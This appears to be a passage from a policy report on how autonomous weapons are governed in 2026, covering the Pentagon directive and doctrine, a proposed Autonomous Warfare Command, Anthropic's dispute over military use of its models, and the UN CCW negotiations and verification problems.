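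### An update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A search of the web and news reports on 4 December found no updated text. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, but the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

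The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while making sure the technology is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that, so this standard doesn't require anyone to approve a shot beforehand. The memorandum criticises rivals for using AI with little regard for human oversight, but doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force.

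A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned of more accidents involving American troops, allied forces and civilians, and pointed out that an opponent might cause one deliberately. American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an opponent tricked a hastily fielded drone into killing villagers near an allied airfield, the host government might close the airfield to American aircraft without the opponent having to attack it.

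Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops and fields these weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders can't judge whether the senior review is an unnecessary barrier or a useful check without knowing how many weapons it has delayed, changed or stopped.

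### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026, before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition is from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the revision, and NDTV republished their account.

A new chapter about the future contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with predicted "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same reasoning leads both sides to delegate in the two-state game.

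The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas." It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. It tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting concludes that automation doesn't replace human thinking.

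A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But "critical" is open to interpretation. Phalanx guns can already search for and fire at targets by themselves, so the claim about targeting is true only if the Pentagon doesn't count their software as AI.

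The doctrine expects AI to help with attacks and also to help check targets by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts hope that software could also compare military records with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. Such a check might have caught the outdated record behind the Minab strike. The person would still make the decision and would have better information, whereas if an AI initiated the attack, she would have to notice the error while she watched.

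Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that the doctrine replaces the directive's reviews. A planner following the new chapter would still need the senior officials' approval for an autonomous attack weapon, unless the updated directive changes that.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A combatant command directs forces from several services for a region or a type of mission. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the new command. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, and he compared the longbow to cheap drones.

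Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its approved mission is to work with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Despite the command's name, these would include drones that people fly by remote control. The published parts of the mission don't mention human approval of attacks.

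Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. The project's leaders are also due to discuss special buying powers and "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of 2026. Services such as the Army recruit, train and equip people, while combatant commands mostly use the forces they receive. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Much of the work could then begin without a vote, although Congress would still control the money.

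Under the 2023 directive, the services submit autonomous weapons for senior review, and combatant commanders use them only as approved. A command with service-like powers might both submit weapons and use them. It would have a strong interest in quick approvals, so the independence of the officials who grant them would matter more. Those officials would remain outside the command unless the updated directive moves or removes their role.

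### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Much of the software comes from private companies, and one of them, Anthropic, tried to set its own limits. It supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used it in the war with Iran, according to NDTV. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that people make the final decision to use force. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

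NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that withdrew its software during a battle could put soldiers in danger. The memorandum also stresses a chain of command from elected leaders to the people carrying out a mission. On this view, a company shouldn't be able to overrule officials who answer to voters.

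Anthropic's reliability argument is about current technology, so better test results could answer it. Its demand that a person make the final decision would be harder to meet, because even a very reliable autonomous weapon would violate it. The directive also requires officials to test a weapon's reliability, so on reliability, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree mainly about who should judge the test results. The Pentagon knows how it intends to use the software and is responsible for the consequences, while Anthropic may know more about how its model fails.

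The Next Web points out that the memorandum's rule would stop a company from withdrawing a model even if the company had safety concerns. If Anthropic found that a model confused ambulances with troop carriers, it could still warn the Pentagon, but officials would decide whether to keep using the model. This arrangement protects troops against a sudden shutdown, but it protects civilians only if someone in government acts on the warning.

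The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. Amodei's phrase includes a ship's automatic guns with a crew watching them if it covers every weapon that can select its own targets, but not if it covers only weapons without a supervisor.

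### What states agreed in Geneva

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States have yet to settle whether to add specific bans and limits for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

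On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the convention agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week, and an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the discussion. The elements are not binding. They include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with the law, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

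The major military powers gave different reasons for wanting to keep talking:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.
- The United States praised the group's work on human judgment and wanted more detail on how existing law applies. It suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
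- China supported developing rules under the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. In its short statement it didn't take a position on whether the rules should bind states.

Austria told the meeting that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing. Before the review conference in November, it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that states open negotiations, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

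The proposal failed. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukrainian forces have tested autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible, since a country at war can want rules for both sides without wanting to give up such weapons alone.

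Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could still end up as a political declaration, and because the conference decides by consensus, Russia and the United States each still have a veto.

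The numbers that supporters cite measure different things. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a state to little, and the 66 parties are only just over half of the convention's members.

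Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider negotiating outside the convention, where opponents of a treaty would have no veto. Supporters could then write stronger rules, but Russia has called other forums counterproductive and would be unlikely to join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against splitting the talks. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence what companies sell and what other armies buy, but it wouldn't give rivals a reason to expect restraint from each other.

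### What the proposals would do to defensive weapons

The agreed elements cover weapons based on what they can do. In a session on 4 September, the chair explained that a weapon's purpose and main function don't matter, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. A ship's gun that can select and attack targets by itself would therefore be included, even though it exists to stop missiles. Included weapons would be subject to the rules on control, risk and accountability, but not necessarily banned.

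The chair also made almost the same distinction as the Pentagon's directive. The description would cover a weapon that finds its own targets within a category, but might not cover one sent after a particular formation that its users have identified.

Turkey said that human control shouldn't mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission limits a person had authorised beforehand. An Aegis crew's if-then rules would fit that reading.

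The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants firmer limits. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, as well as those whose effects nobody can predict. It would let the rest target only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a missile or a tank, but not a civilian truck carrying ammunition. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict others.

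| Rule or proposal | Supervised automatic defence against missiles | Drone that searches an area for tanks | Weapon that selects people as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | allowed without senior review | allowed after two senior reviews | allowed after two senior reviews |
| Russia's position | existing law only | existing law only | existing law only |
| ICRC proposal | allowed within limits | allowed within limits, if predictable | banned |
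| Stop Killer Robots proposal | restricted; banned if people can't meaningfully control it | restricted; banned if people can't meaningfully control it | banned |

The ICRC's proposal would still allow most missile defence, because an incoming missile is military by nature and has nobody on board. It would rule out letting a drone choose its aiming point at a gas station, as Ukrainian officials say the drone over Zaporizhzhia was meant to do, because a gas station isn't a military object by nature. Defending a base on land would be harder. An automatic gun would be allowed to shoot at rockets, but not at attacking soldiers or a civilian car loaded with explosives. A person would have to decide whether to fire in those cases, often with very little time.

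Some supporters of autonomy would call this a serious handicap. How serious it is depends on how often a base faces attackers on foot or in civilian vehicles who arrive too quickly for a guard to respond. Software is also most likely to confuse an attacker with a frightened civilian in those situations.

### How anyone could check compliance

Turkey also told the expert group that its report should not require states to share source code or training data. An inspector without access to the code could only watch how the weapon behaves.

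A hypothetical case shows how little inspections might prove. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has secretly installed a forbidden attack mode on 100 of them. If inspectors examine 50 drones chosen at random and always recognise the forbidden mode, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. Examining 300 raises this to about 95 per cent. But if a technician can install the mode from a laptop in ten minutes, the state can leave it off all 10,000 drones until a war begins, and inspectors could examine every drone before then without finding it.

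Defining weapons by capability makes the inspector's job even harder, because she has to establish what a weapon could do, which a demonstration may not reveal. For example, a gun shown in manual mode may still be capable of automatic fire.

A ban on targeting people would be easier to check after an attack, because investigators can examine the victims and the wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials say they could read a drone's list of target types because its memory was unencrypted. Encryption or a larger explosion could have prevented that. Investigators would also have to show that the weapon selected a person rather than a vehicle with a person beside it.

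Records of who authorised an attack would help if states kept them honestly. Each state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its weapons' software, a short code that changes when someone alters the program but doesn't reveal how the program works. If investigators recovered a drone with readable memory, they could check whether it was running a declared version. This might meet part of Turkey's objection, but someone would still have to test the declared version to find out what it does.

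The voluntary exchanges the United States suggested would be much easier to arrange. India also wanted a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed principles. Such meetings could spread good practice among states that want it, but a state that let its weapons choose targets freely could describe careful procedures as convincingly as a state that followed them.

In September, France and the United States both raised another gap in verification. The expert group didn't settle when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review when a change is substantial enough, but the agreed elements contain no equivalent rule. Without one, a state could truthfully report that its lawyers had approved a drone, even if none of them had seen the version of the software that now chooses the drone's targets.
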